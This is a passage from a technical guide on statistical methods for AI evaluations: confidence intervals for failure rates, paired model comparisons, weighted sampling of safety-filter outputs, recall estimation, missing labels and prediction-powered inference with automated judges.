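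Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true failure rate, while Wilson and Jeffreys are designed to have coverage close to 95% on average across rates. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.65% and the sample size is again 400. About 7% of samples contain no failures, and for those samples the Jeffreys interval has an upper limit of 0.63%, just below the true rate. Overall, the Jeffreys interval contains the true rate in 91% of samples, compared with 95% for Wilson and 98% for Clopper-Pearson.

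The approximate methods still do far better than the normal interval. For samples of 20, *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports average coverage of 85.1% for the normal interval and 95.3% for Wilson. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* reports that Wilson's lowest coverage in simulations was 89%, with 11 items and a true rate of 95%. The Agresti-Coull interval's coverage never fell below 92.5% in the same simulations.

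The guarantee makes the interval wider. Thulin shows that a Clopper-Pearson interval is wider than a Wilson or Jeffreys interval by about 1/n on average, which is 5 percentage points for 20 items and a quarter of a point for 400. When the true rate is 5%, achieving an average width of 5 points takes 329 items with Clopper-Pearson and roughly 290 with Jeffreys.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend Wilson or Jeffreys intervals for small samples and Agresti-Coull for larger ones. They warn that textbook rules for when the normal interval is safe "cannot be trusted". But according to Thulin, some regulators require exact intervals, and that seems the better policy for claims that a dangerous failure is rare. Such claims depend only on the upper limit, and the coverage of a two-sided interval can hide errors at one end. *Locally correct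 confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) examined one-sided limits for samples of 20 and found that the normal method covers too little at low rates and too much at high ones.

A 95% Bayesian interval has exactly 95% coverage on average if the true rates occur as often as the prior assumes, but its coverage at a particular rate can be much lower. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time and the test has ten items. Under a uniform prior, the interval after one failure starts at 2.3%, just above the true rate, and more failures move it higher. The interval therefore contains the true rate only when the test shows no failures, which happens 82% of the time. Rates as low as 2% are unlikely under the uniform prior, which makes it a poor choice for a test of rare failures.

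### The case against the normal interval in AI tests

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova tested these intervals on simulated AI evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in total.

With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often in smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of the intended coverage. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to the intended coverage at every test size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. In published results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition, some models' normal intervals had zero width or extended past 100%.

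The simulation favours the Bayesian interval, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried true rates concentrated around 17%, 50% and 83%, and fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. When the prior didn't match the distribution of true rates, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small tests, but this problem shrank as the tests grew. None of these variations focuses on failure rates of 1% or less, where the uniform prior is least suitable.

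For clustered questions, they simulated groups whose success rates vary around the model's overall rate. In small tests, intervals based on clustered standard errors did not have the right coverage, which agrees with Qiu's results for tests with ten templates. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals with the right coverage. This method draws 10,000 pairs of candidate values, one for the overall rate and one for the similarity within groups, and weights each pair by how probable the observed results would be if those values were true.

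This evidence has the same weakness as before, because the Bayesian model assumes the same process that generated the data. The simulated clustering was also strong, with an implied average intraclass correlation of about 0.6, compared with about 0.28 in Miller's multilingual mathematics test. The reported variations change the overall success rate but not the distribution of cluster strength, so they don't show how the method performs if its assumption about clustering is wrong.

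The simulation of two models answering the same questions drew both success rates uniformly and correlated the models' answers, with an average correlation of about 0.33. In small tests, every non-Bayesian interval tried for the difference between the rates had too little coverage, including the normal interval for paired data. The Bayesian interval did better, mainly when the models' true rates were far apart. When the rates were equal, its coverage was very similar to that of the paired normal interval.

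The paper does not set a sample size at which the normal interval becomes safe. Bowyer and colleagues say they worded the title to avoid implying one, because the size needed depends on the test. Results from medicine support them: in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) studied intervals on real data from 24 image-analysis tasks. The sample needed for reliable coverage ranged from a few dozen cases to several thousand, depending on factors such as the performance metric. For failure rates, the expected number of failures is a better guide than the number of items. A sample of 400 is ample at a failure rate of 30%, but at 0.1% it gives the 33% coverage calculated above.

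### Simulations with fixed and real failure rates

Arawjo ran a broader comparison to choose the default methods for evalstats, his free software package for analysing AI evaluations. The comparison covered pass/fail scores, continuous scores between 0 and 1, and ratings from 1 to 5, mostly with 15 to 100 items. For pass/fail tests of a single model, he set the true pass rate to each of twelve values from 2% to 98% and simulated 2,000 tests for each combination of pass rate and number of items.

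He also tested the intervals on real results. One collection paired 15 models with one benchmark each, and another ran six models on nine benchmarks. He repeatedly drew small random subsets of these results and checked whether each interval contained the average over the full benchmark.

The table shows his results for 95% intervals on a single pass rate. "Worst coverage" means the lowest coverage for any combination of pass rate and test size.

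| Interval | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Average width | Average coverage, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 points | 90.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 points | 91.0% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 points | 95.8% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 points | 95.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 points | 97.5% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 94.9% | 81.0% | 20.9 points | 95.9% |

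Two of the worst cases closely match the arithmetic for ten items and a failure rate of 2%. About 82% of such samples contain no failures, so the normal interval can cover the true rate at most 18% of the time. The uniform-prior interval covers the true rate 82% of the time, as calculated earlier. Simulation noise can account for the small differences.

The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals scored best on a measure that combines an interval's width with a penalty for missing the true value. Arawjo chose Wilson for a single pass rate because he preferred a non-Bayesian method. He recommends other intervals for scores that are not simply pass or fail.

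He advises most firmly against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 items. If a sample contains no failures, its random re-draws contain none either, so the interval is again [0, 0]. For a single pass rate, the simplest version's interval contained the true value 69% of the time with 15 items and 91% with 100. For differences between two models on pass/fail items, none of the bootstrap variants he tested reached 95% coverage in the simulations, even with 100 items.

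The bootstrap did better on real benchmarks than in the simulations. For the difference between two models, the simplest version's coverage was 94.9% with 80 items and 95.5% with 100, compared with 87.2% and 88.6% in the simulations. The simulations deliberately included models that almost always pass or almost always fail, and pairs whose disagreements nearly all favor the same model. A safety test with few failures is closer to those cases than to an ordinary benchmark, so the warning about the bootstrap applies fully to such tests.

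### Which interval for paired results?

For the difference between two models on the same pass/fail items, Arawjo recommends the *Bonett-Price interval*. Let b be the number of items that only model A gets right and c the number that only model B gets right. The method adds one item to each count, which adds two items to the total. With u = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and v = (c + 1)/(n + 2), the interval is

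(u − v) ± 1.96 × √[ (u + v − (u − v)²) / (n + 2) ]

Suppose models A and B answer the same 30 questions and disagree on four, which only A gets right. The paired normal interval for A's lead runs from 1.0 to 25.7 points, which suggests that A is better. The Bonett-Price interval runs from −1.9 to 26.9 points, so it includes zero. The Bonett-Price result is more sensible, because four disagreements between equally good models would all favour the same model one time in eight. If the two models never disagreed, the normal interval would be [0, 0], while the Bonett-Price interval would extend 8.7 points either side of zero.

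Bowyer and colleagues recommend their paired Bayesian interval instead, but did not test Bonett-Price. Arawjo tested both and concluded that Bonett-Price performs better. The table gives his results for simulated pass/fail data. An interval that excludes zero is a false alarm if the models are equally good and a detection if they differ.

| Interval for the difference | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Average width | False alarms | Detections |
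|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett-Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 26.1 points | 1.2% | 20.4% |
| Paired Bayesian | 97.4% | 89.0% | 26.7 points | 2.3% | 24.4% |
| Bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 18.6 points | 2.3% | 25.6% |

Bowyer and colleagues averaged coverage over success rates and correlations drawn from the distributions their method assumes, whereas Arawjo used a fixed list of scenarios, including very lopsided ones, and gave particular weight to the worst result. He had already rejected a method with narrower intervals because its worst coverage was 80%.

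Arawjo's case for Bonett-Price over the Bayesian interval is weaker than his case against the bootstrap. Each paired scenario had only 300 simulated tests, so a coverage of about 90% has a standard error of 1.7 points. Chance could therefore explain much of the gap between the two methods' coverage, 91.7% and 89.0%. Both methods keep false alarm rates well below the permitted 5%, and the Bayesian interval detects more real differences. Arawjo's preference partly reflects his stated policy of choosing slightly cautious methods.

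Test size is a clearer reason to prefer Bonett-Price, because Arawjo reports that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items. The cause is probably the way the software calculates the interval rather than the Bayesian model itself. The software draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior. As the data grow, fewer of these values remain plausible, so the limits of the interval depend on only a handful of draws. More draws should help, but Bonett-Price needs only the formula above.

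## How is a metric estimated when only some of the outputs are labelled?

Expert labels are expensive, so evaluators often label only some of a model's outputs. They can correct for almost any way of choosing which outputs to label if they know the probability that each one was chosen. Without those probabilities, they may learn very little from the labels about the remaining outputs.

### A simple random sample

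The 400 labels in the opening example are a simple random sample, because every possible set of 400 outputs has the same chance of selection. The standard error of the estimated rate is the ordinary one multiplied by the *finite-population correction*, √(1 − n/N), where n is the number of labels and N the number of outputs:

SE = √(1 − n/N) × √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

Here the correction is 0.98, which explains the earlier difference between 1.19 and 1.16 points. At a rate of 6%, a 95% interval of plus or minus 1 point requires about 1,790 labels for the rate in this pile and about 2,170 for the rate in the superpopulation.

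### Unequal chances of selection

In a simple random sample, most of the labels go to outputs that are very probably harmless. Suppose a safety filter flags 1,000 of 10,000 outputs. Of the flagged outputs, 40% are harmful, compared with 1% of the other 9,000. The 10,000 outputs therefore include 400 + 90 = 490 harmful ones, a rate of 4.9%.

The reviewers label 200 random outputs from each group and find 80 harmful ones among the flagged outputs and 2 among the rest. The raw average is 82/400, or 20.5%. That is over four times the true rate, because half the labels come from the flagged group, which makes up a tenth of all outputs.

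The *Horvitz-Thompson estimator* corrects for this by inverse-probability weighting. It divides each score sᵢ by the output's selection probability πᵢ, adds up the results and divides by N:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ/πᵢ

A flagged output had a 1 in 5 chance of selection, so it counts five times. An unflagged output had a 1 in 45 chance and counts 45 times. The labels therefore stand for 80 × 5 + 2 × 45 = 490 harmful outputs, and the estimate is 4.9%.

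The estimator is unbiased because output i adds sᵢ/πᵢ to the sum with probability πᵢ and otherwise adds nothing, so its average contribution is πᵢ × sᵢ/πᵢ = sᵢ. This holds no matter how bad the filter is, as long as the evaluator knows every selection probability and none is zero.

The Horvitz-Thompson estimate can behave oddly when the number of labels is itself random. Imagine a program that selects each of 10,000 outputs independently with a probability of 4%. If every output is harmful and the program happens to select 420 of them, the estimate is 420 × 25 / 10,000, or 105%. The *Hájek estimator* avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights wᵢ = 1/πᵢ instead of by N:

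estimate = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

It gives 100% here. The Hájek estimator has a small bias, because its denominator also varies from sample to sample, but the bias shrinks as the sample grows. In the filter example the weights always add up to exactly 10,000, so the two estimators agree. When the draws are independent, or nearly so, the standard error of the Hájek estimate is approximately

SE = √[ Σ wᵢ²(sᵢ − estimate)² ] / Σ wᵢ

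Pinterest uses a ratio of weighted sums like this one to measure what share of its users' views go to content that breaks a policy. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company draws a new sample every day. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from a safety model. A small constant added to the risk score keeps every item's chance above zero. The risk score affects only which items get a label, so a worse safety model should widen the interval without biasing the estimate. (The labels come from a language model, whose own errors need a separate correction.)

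Pinterest's dashboards also show an effective sample size, which Dobi and colleagues calculate from the weights with another of Kish's formulas:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For the filter example, Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 244, but the 400 labels are as precise as almost 900 simple random ones because the filter's flags are informative about harm. If the flags were unrelated to harm, 244 would be correct, since the reviewers would have wasted labels on an arbitrary tenth of the outputs. The formula uses only the weights and not the scores, so it can be used to detect very uneven weights but can't replace the standard error. Putting 244 into the ordinary formula would give a standard error of 1.38 points, nearly twice the correct value.

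### How to divide the labels between groups

Statisticians call groups that an evaluator samples separately *strata*. Write W for a stratum's share of the pile, S for the standard deviation of the scores within it, and n for its number of labels. The standard error of the weighted estimate is then

SE = √[ Σ over strata of W²S²/n ]

Differences between strata don't appear in the formula, because the evaluator knows the exact size of each stratum. For a finite bank, each term is also multiplied by the share of its stratum that is unlabelled.

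*Neyman allocation* minimises this standard error by giving each stratum labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.10 among unflagged outputs and 0.49 among flagged ones, so the best split of 400 labels is 259 for unflagged outputs and 141 for flagged ones.

| Design | Unflagged labels | Flagged labels | Standard error | With finite-population correction |
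|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 360 | about 40 | 1.08 points | 1.06 points |
| Proportional to size | 360 | 40 | 0.91 points | 0.89 points |
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 0.72 points | 0.70 points |
| Neyman | 259 | 141 | 0.69 points | 0.67 points |

The equal split is almost as good as the best one, so an evaluator needs only a rough estimate of the standard deviations. But a very inaccurate estimate can substantially increase the standard error. If the filter's scores implied that 99.9% of the flagged outputs were harmful, that stratum would seem to have almost no variation, and Neyman allocation would give it only 14 labels. The standard error would then rise to 1.39 points, higher than with a simple random sample.

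In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) estimated an image classifier's accuracy on many datasets. Dividing the images into ten strata by predicted accuracy made the estimate up to about ten times as efficient as simple random sampling, but didn't help on some datasets. In theory, proportional allocation is never less precise than simple random sampling when the strata are large, but Neyman allocation was sometimes less precise because it relied on predicted standard deviations. On one dataset, it assigned too few labels to the images on which the classifier was most confident, even though the classifier's results on those images varied considerably.

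Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found the same problem with language models. They used 19 question-answering systems and counted an answer as successful if its cited evidence supported it. They measured the *mean squared error*, the average squared distance between estimate and truth, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias. Allocating labels by the automatic scores' predicted uncertainty reduced this error for 13 of the 19 systems, compared with proportional allocation over ten strata. The change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the automatic scores in the top stratum were close to 1, but human reviewers accepted only 77% of the answers there, and this allocation had cut the stratum's labels from 25 to 5.

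They advise starting with five to ten strata based on an automatic score, or fewer if labels are scarce, and allocating labels in proportion to each stratum's size. That seems right for a team with no earlier labels. On three collections of human preference data, sampling without score strata gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than this design.

### Strata from a surrogate model

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, build the strata from a *surrogate*, which is a smaller and cheaper model than the one under test. The surrogate answers every question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum. The method divides the rest into four strata by *semantic entropy*, a measure of how much the answers differ in meaning. For each stratum it then calculates p, the average share of answers that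 match the surrogate's most common answer, and sets the number of labels in proportion to

stratum size × ( √[p(1 − p)] + 0.75 )

On MMLU-Redux, a test of academic knowledge, the method needed 144 labels to match the mean squared error of simple random sampling with 200 labels, which is 28% fewer. The reductions on three other benchmarks were 26.7%, 21.8% and 15.0%, and the average across all four was 22.9%.

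The constant 0.75 makes the method cautious. Because the square root never exceeds 0.5, no stratum can get more than 1.67 times as many labels per question as another, apart from rounding. This limits the harm an overconfident surrogate can do. Results from Liu, Zou and colleagues support this kind of caution. They found that making the automatic scores' probabilities less extreme lowered the error in 20 of 27 comparisons, and making them more extreme raised it in 26.

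Small differences in the surrogate experiments may be noise. In one test with 100 labels, the method's error was 80.7% of the error under simple random sampling, compared with 85.7% for an allocation based on the true standard deviations. The true standard deviations give the best possible allocation, so chance probably explains most of that gap. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so the savings may not carry over to open-ended outputs.

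*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) shows that when the estimate also uses judge scores, more labels should go where the judge's errors vary most. *TS-Neyman* (2026) estimates the standard deviations as labels arrive, so later selection probabilities depend on earlier results.

### Do stratified intervals have the right coverage?

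The surrogate experiments measured squared error, not coverage. A small squared error does not guarantee a valid interval and can even hide a growing bias. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (Zhu, Wu and Xu, 2026) studied a method that chose which outputs of a text classifier to label. With 60 to 100 labels, the method consistently overestimated the classifier's accuracy, but its root mean squared error barely changed. The weighted estimate from fixed strata does not have this bias, but its standard error can be unreliable because the evaluator has to estimate it from a few labels in each stratum.

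In the filter example, the reviewers label 200 unflagged outputs, of which 1% are harmful on average, and in 13% of samples they find no harmful ones. In those samples, the estimated standard error leaves out the unflagged stratum, and the interval usually ends below the true rate. Overall, the 95% normal interval contains the true rate in only about 89% of samples, even with 400 labels.

Liu, Zou and colleagues report coverage between 93.75% and 95.08% across the 19 systems, with 250 labels per system and allocations fixed in advance. With 100 labels, coverage for one system fell to 85.5%. In another dataset, spreading 100 labels over 40 strata left 30 strata with just two labels each, too few for a stable standard error. The researchers suggest merging such strata or giving them more labels, then rechecking coverage on data that are already fully labelled.

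### The recall of a safety filter

The developer may care more about how well the filter works than about the overall rate of harm. *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, here 40%. *Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of harmful outputs that the filter flags, here 400 of 490, or 81.6%.

Labels on flagged outputs are enough to estimate precision but not recall, because recall's denominator includes the harmful outputs that the filter missed. If the reviewers labelled every flagged output and nothing else, the filter might have missed from 0 to 9,000 harmful outputs, and its recall could be anywhere between 4.3% and 100%. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), an audit of the social network's moderation, therefore measured recall on a random sample of all posts.

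With labels from both groups, the evaluator estimates the number of harmful outputs caught, A, and the number missed, B, and calculates recall as A/(A + B). Its approximate standard error is

SE = √[ B² Var(A) + A² Var(B) ] / (A + B)²

With 200 labels in each group, A is 400 with a standard error of 35, and B is 90 with a standard error of 63. The standard error of recall is 10.6 points, and more than 98% of the variance comes from the unflagged outputs.

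The best way to divide the labels therefore differs between recall and the overall rate, so an evaluator who needs both has to compromise. The equal split reduced the standard error of the overall rate from 1.08 to 0.72 points, but it raises the standard error of recall above the 8.7 points or so that a simple random sample would give. The best split for recall gives about 356 of the 400 labels to unflagged outputs and lowers recall's standard error to 8.4 points.

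None of these designs estimates recall precisely, because 400 random outputs contain only about 20 harmful ones. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), which concerns programs that search the records of AI agents for rule violations, notes that a recall estimate's margin of error depends on the number of true violations in the labelled set. When violations are rare, finding enough of them by random sampling requires labelling many records.

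The normal interval is also a poor choice for recall. In the example it runs from 61% to 102%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* found that in a typical case the recall estimate was strongly biased and its distribution was far from normal. A simple alternative is to calculate an interval for the number of missed outputs and convert it to an interval for recall. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 2 harmful outputs in 200 is 0.12% to 3.57%, or 11 to 321 missed outputs. Treating the 400 caught outputs as known gives an interval for recall of 55% to 97%.

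User reports can narrow that range from one side. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, point out that each confirmed report of harmful content left up on a platform is a known miss. If users report unflagged outputs and reviewers confirm that 60 different ones are harmful, the filter missed at least 60, and its recall is at most 400/460, or 87%. This upper limit is valid because any unreported misses would only lower recall further. The reports can't be used to estimate recall itself, because the people who report content are not a random sample of users.

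### Labels missing for unknown reasons

Sometimes the selection probabilities are unknown. A team may inherit 400 labels with no record of how the outputs were chosen, or reviewers may skip part of a planned sample.

Labels are *missing at random* if, among outputs with the same recorded features, the chance of having a label does not depend on the score. Despite the name, that chance may differ between groups. Suppose the equal split in the filter example was unplanned and arose because reviewers preferred to label flagged outputs. If their choices within each group did not depend on harm, the evaluator can use the share of each group that has a label to estimate its selection probability. The weighted estimate is again 4.9%.

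Labels are *missing not at random* if the chance of having a label depends on the score even among outputs with the same recorded features. For example, reviewers might skip outputs they find disturbing. Suppose they finish 90% of the harmless outputs in a random sample of 400 but only 60% of the 24 harmful ones. On average they will label 338 harmless and 14 harmful outputs, and the estimate will be 4.1% instead of 6%. The 352 finished labels would look the same if the true rate were 4.1% and the reviewers had skipped outputs at random. We can't tell from the data alone which assumption is right, and the standard error doesn't include this uncertainty.

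*Worst-case bounds*, often called Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski, require no assumptions about the missing labels. The lower bound is the rate if every unlabelled output is harmless, and the upper bound is the rate if every one is harmful. Suppose we don't know how the 400 labelled outputs in the opening example were chosen. Between 24 and 10,024 of the 10,400 outputs are then harmful, so the rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 96.4%. The same labels gave an interval of 3.7% to 8.3% when the outputs were drawn at random.

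The distance between the bounds equals the share of labels that are missing, so the bounds are much more useful when few labels are missing. If reviewers draw 400 outputs at random, label 380 and find 24 harmful ones, the rate in the sample is between 24/400 and 44/400, or 6% and 11%. Extending this range by 1.96 standard errors at each end to account for sampling error gives an interval of 3.7% to 14.1%.

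An evaluator can also make an assumption weaker than missing at random. If the unlabelled outputs in the opening example are harmful at between half and twice the labelled rate of 6%, the rate across all 10,400 outputs is between 3.1% and 11.8%. The evaluator has to defend the choice of half and twice, and readers may disagree with it. Agarwal and colleagues, who were unsure what share of successful appeals a platform had granted by mistake, recommend publishing the value at which the conclusion would fail. A claim by the developer that fewer than 10% of the 10,400 outputs are harmful would fail if the unlabelled outputs were harmful at about 1.7 times the labelled rate or more. Readers can then judge whether the unknown selection process could have produced a difference that large.

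## How can an automated judge and a few human labels be combined?

A random sample of human labels gives an unbiased estimate, but in the opening example it leaves 10,000 of the 10,400 outputs unread. An automated judge can score all of them cheaply. It makes mistakes, so its scores can't replace the labels. However, an evaluator can use the labelled outputs to estimate the judge's average error, then subtract that error from the judge's average score across all 10,400 outputs.

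### Why more judge scores are not enough

Suppose the judge scores the 400 labelled outputs as follows. It also flags 800 of the other 10,000, or 8%.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: harmful | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Reviewers: harmless | 16 | 360 | 376 |
| Total | 36 | 364 | 400 |

If the evaluator treats the judge's scores as labels, the estimated rate of harm is 836/10,400, or 8.0%, with a standard error of only 0.27 percentage points and a 95% interval from 7.5% to 8.6%. But this interval is for how often the judge flags outputs, and the judge's false alarms outnumber the harmful outputs it misses by four to one.

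If the judge is biased, scoring more outputs makes the confidence interval less likely to contain the true rate. For example, if the true rate of harm is 6% and the judge flags 8% in the long run, the normal interval from the judge's scores contains the true rate in about 93% of samples of 100 outputs, about 35% of samples of 1,000, and almost none of samples of 10,000.

A judge can have this problem even when its agreement with the reviewers is high. The judge in the example agrees with them on 380 of 400 outputs, or 95%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with an agreement rate of r can be biased by as much as 1 − r in either direction, which happens when all its errors go the same way. At 95% agreement, the judge could therefore overrate one model by 5 points and underrate another by 5, reversing the order of two models whose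 true scores are almost 10 points apart.

Reversals are a particular risk when a weaker model judges stronger ones. If the judge's own answers serve as the answer key, a stronger model loses a point whenever it correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong. For questions with two possible answers, Dorner and colleagues prove that the judge completely reverses the models' ranking if each model is right wherever the judge is right. In a more realistic experiment, they used Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of the questions in the MMLU knowledge test correctly, to grade ten leading models on MMLU. The resulting ranking was very different from the true one.

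### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) starts with the judge's average score and adds the average difference between label and judge score on the labelled outputs. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it under this name in 2023, though for simple averages it is equivalent to a method that Chaganty and colleagues published in 2018. Write y for a label, f for a judge score, n for the number of labelled outputs and U for the number of unlabelled ones. A bar means an average:

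estimate = f̄(unlabelled) + [ ȳ − f̄(labelled) ]

In the example this is 8% + (6% − 9%), or 5%.

The estimate is unbiased if the reviewers label a random sample, because the judge's average score then has the same expected value, μ, on the labelled and the unlabelled outputs. The expected value of the estimate is therefore μ + E[y] − μ = E[y], the true rate. This holds for any judge, even one that flags outputs at random.

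The two parts of the estimate come from different outputs, so if the outputs are independent, their variances add up:

Var = Var(f)/U + Var(y − f)/n

On the labelled outputs, y − f is +1 for the 4 misses, −1 for the 16 false alarms and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 20/400 − 0.03², or 0.0491. The variance of the judge's scores on the unlabelled outputs is 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.0736. The standard error is therefore

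√( 0.0736/10,000 + 0.0491/400 ) = 1.14 points

This is barely better than the 1.19 points from the labels alone. About 94% of the variance comes from the 400 labelled outputs, so more judge scores would hardly reduce it.

The proof requires the evaluator to fix the judge before looking at the labels. A team that adjusts the judge's prompt until it matches the 400 labels will underestimate the judge's errors on the other outputs. Arawjo counts even informal adjustments as a violation and advises tuning the judge on a separate set. The labelled and unlabelled outputs must also come from the same source, because the judge's average error may differ between last month's outputs and this month's. If the outputs had unequal but known chances of selection, the evaluator can weight the judge's error on each labelled output by the inverse of that output's selection probability.

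### How much weight should the judge get?

The judge flagged 9% of the labelled outputs but only 8% of the unlabelled ones. This suggests that the reviewers drew slightly more harmful outputs than average by chance, so the estimate should be a little below 6%. PPI lowers it by the full percentage point, which is too much because many flagged outputs are harmless. Among the labelled outputs, 55.6% of the flagged ones and 1.1% of the unflagged ones are harmful. A one-point drop in the flag rate therefore implies a drop of only about 0.54 points in the rate of harmful outputs.

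Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight λ to control the size of the adjustment:

estimate = ȳ + λ × [ f̄(unlabelled) − f̄(labelled) ]

With λ = 0 the evaluator ignores the judge, and λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, because the term in brackets is zero on average. Its variance is

Var(y)/n + λ² × Var(f) × (1/n + 1/U) − 2λ × Cov(y, f)/n

This is a quadratic in λ, and setting its derivative to zero gives the best weight:

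λ = Cov(y, f) / [ (1 + n/U) × Var(f) ]

Choosing λ in this way is called *power tuning*. On the labelled outputs, Cov(y, f) is 20/400 − 0.06 × 0.09, or 0.0446, and Var(f) is 0.09 × 0.91, or 0.0819. So λ is 0.52, the estimate is 5.5% and the standard error is 0.91 points. (Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate Var(f) from all the outputs. That gives a λ of 0.58 and an estimate of 5.4%, with the same standard error.)

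| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 8.0% | 0.27 points | 7.5% to 8.6% |
| Labels alone | 6.0% | 1.19 points | 3.7% to 8.3% |
| PPI, untuned | 5.0% | 1.14 points | 2.8% to 7.2% |
| PPI, tuned | 5.5% | 0.91 points | 3.7% to 7.3% |

These standard errors apply to the superpopulation. For the rate among the 10,400 existing outputs, the standard error of tuned PPI falls to 0.88 points, compared with 1.16 for the labels alone.

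Untuned PPI can have a higher variance than using the labels alone. With many unlabelled outputs, its variance is lower only if Cov(y, f) is more than half of Var(f). The judge in the example narrowly meets this condition, and wouldn't meet it with a few more false alarms. With the best λ, the variance is never higher than with the labels alone. In simulations with 10,000 unlabelled outputs, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that tuned PPI behaved like untuned PPI when predictions were accurate and like the labels alone when they were poor. When accuracy was between these extremes, tuned PPI clearly beat both.

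For 0/1 scores, tuned PPI has the smallest variance any method can achieve in large samples without further assumptions about the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves this, and also shows that even untuned PPI has a smaller variance than correction by the judge's sensitivity and specificity. For ratings with more than two levels, a single weight may not be enough. If human reviewers rate outputs that the judge scored 3 or 4 the same, but rate those it scored 5 much higher, a flexible model that predicts the human label from the judge's score can work better than a straight line.

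### How many labels is a judge worth?

Putting the best λ back into the variance formula gives

Var = [ Var(y)/n ] × [ 1 − ρ²(1 − n/N) ]

where ρ is the correlation between labels and judge scores and N = n + U is the total number of outputs. The labels alone have a variance of Var(y)/n, so the judge multiplies the effective number of labels by

1 / [ 1 − ρ²(1 − n/N) ]

In the example, ρ² is 0.0446²/(0.0564 × 0.0819), or 0.43. Combining the 400 labels with the judge's scores therefore gives an estimate as precise as 683 labels would give without a judge. Even if the judge scored an unlimited number of outputs, that number would rise only to about 703, because the remaining uncertainty is about the judge's errors, and only more labels can reduce it.

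Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, measured a similar limit on a shopping search benchmark. With human labels for 30 search queries, the standard error of the share of relevant results was 4.45 points. Adding scores from Claude 3 Sonnet on 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, about what human labels for 48 queries would give without a judge. Scoring only 3,000 queries gave nearly the same standard error. A better judge isn't always worth the higher price, since Claude 3 Haiku reduced the standard error to 3.86 points for $79, compared with $946 for Sonnet.

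Arawjo recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4. In his simulations, such a judge improved precision about as much as having 1.5 times as many labels. He considers a judge with ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. These are only rules of thumb, because the value of the extra precision depends on how hard it is to get more labels. With 30 labels among 300 outputs, using a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 is equivalent to adding about 17 labels. Someone who can label 17 more outputs in an hour may not want to build and check a judge.

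### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

A judge helps least when a new model is too capable for people to assess easily, which is also when evaluators most want help. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited judge scores. The result assumes that the outputs to be labelled are chosen at random and that both the judge and the labellers give 0/1 scores. A slightly weaker limit holds if the judge gives continuous scores.

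Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also correct 90% of the time. The judge is most useful if it rejects every wrong answer and its only errors are rejections of correct answers. It then rejects 20% of the answers, half of which are correct. This gives a ρ² of 0.44, so each human label used with the judge is worth at most 1.8 human labels used alone. As both accuracies rise together towards 100%, this figure approaches 2 but never reaches it.

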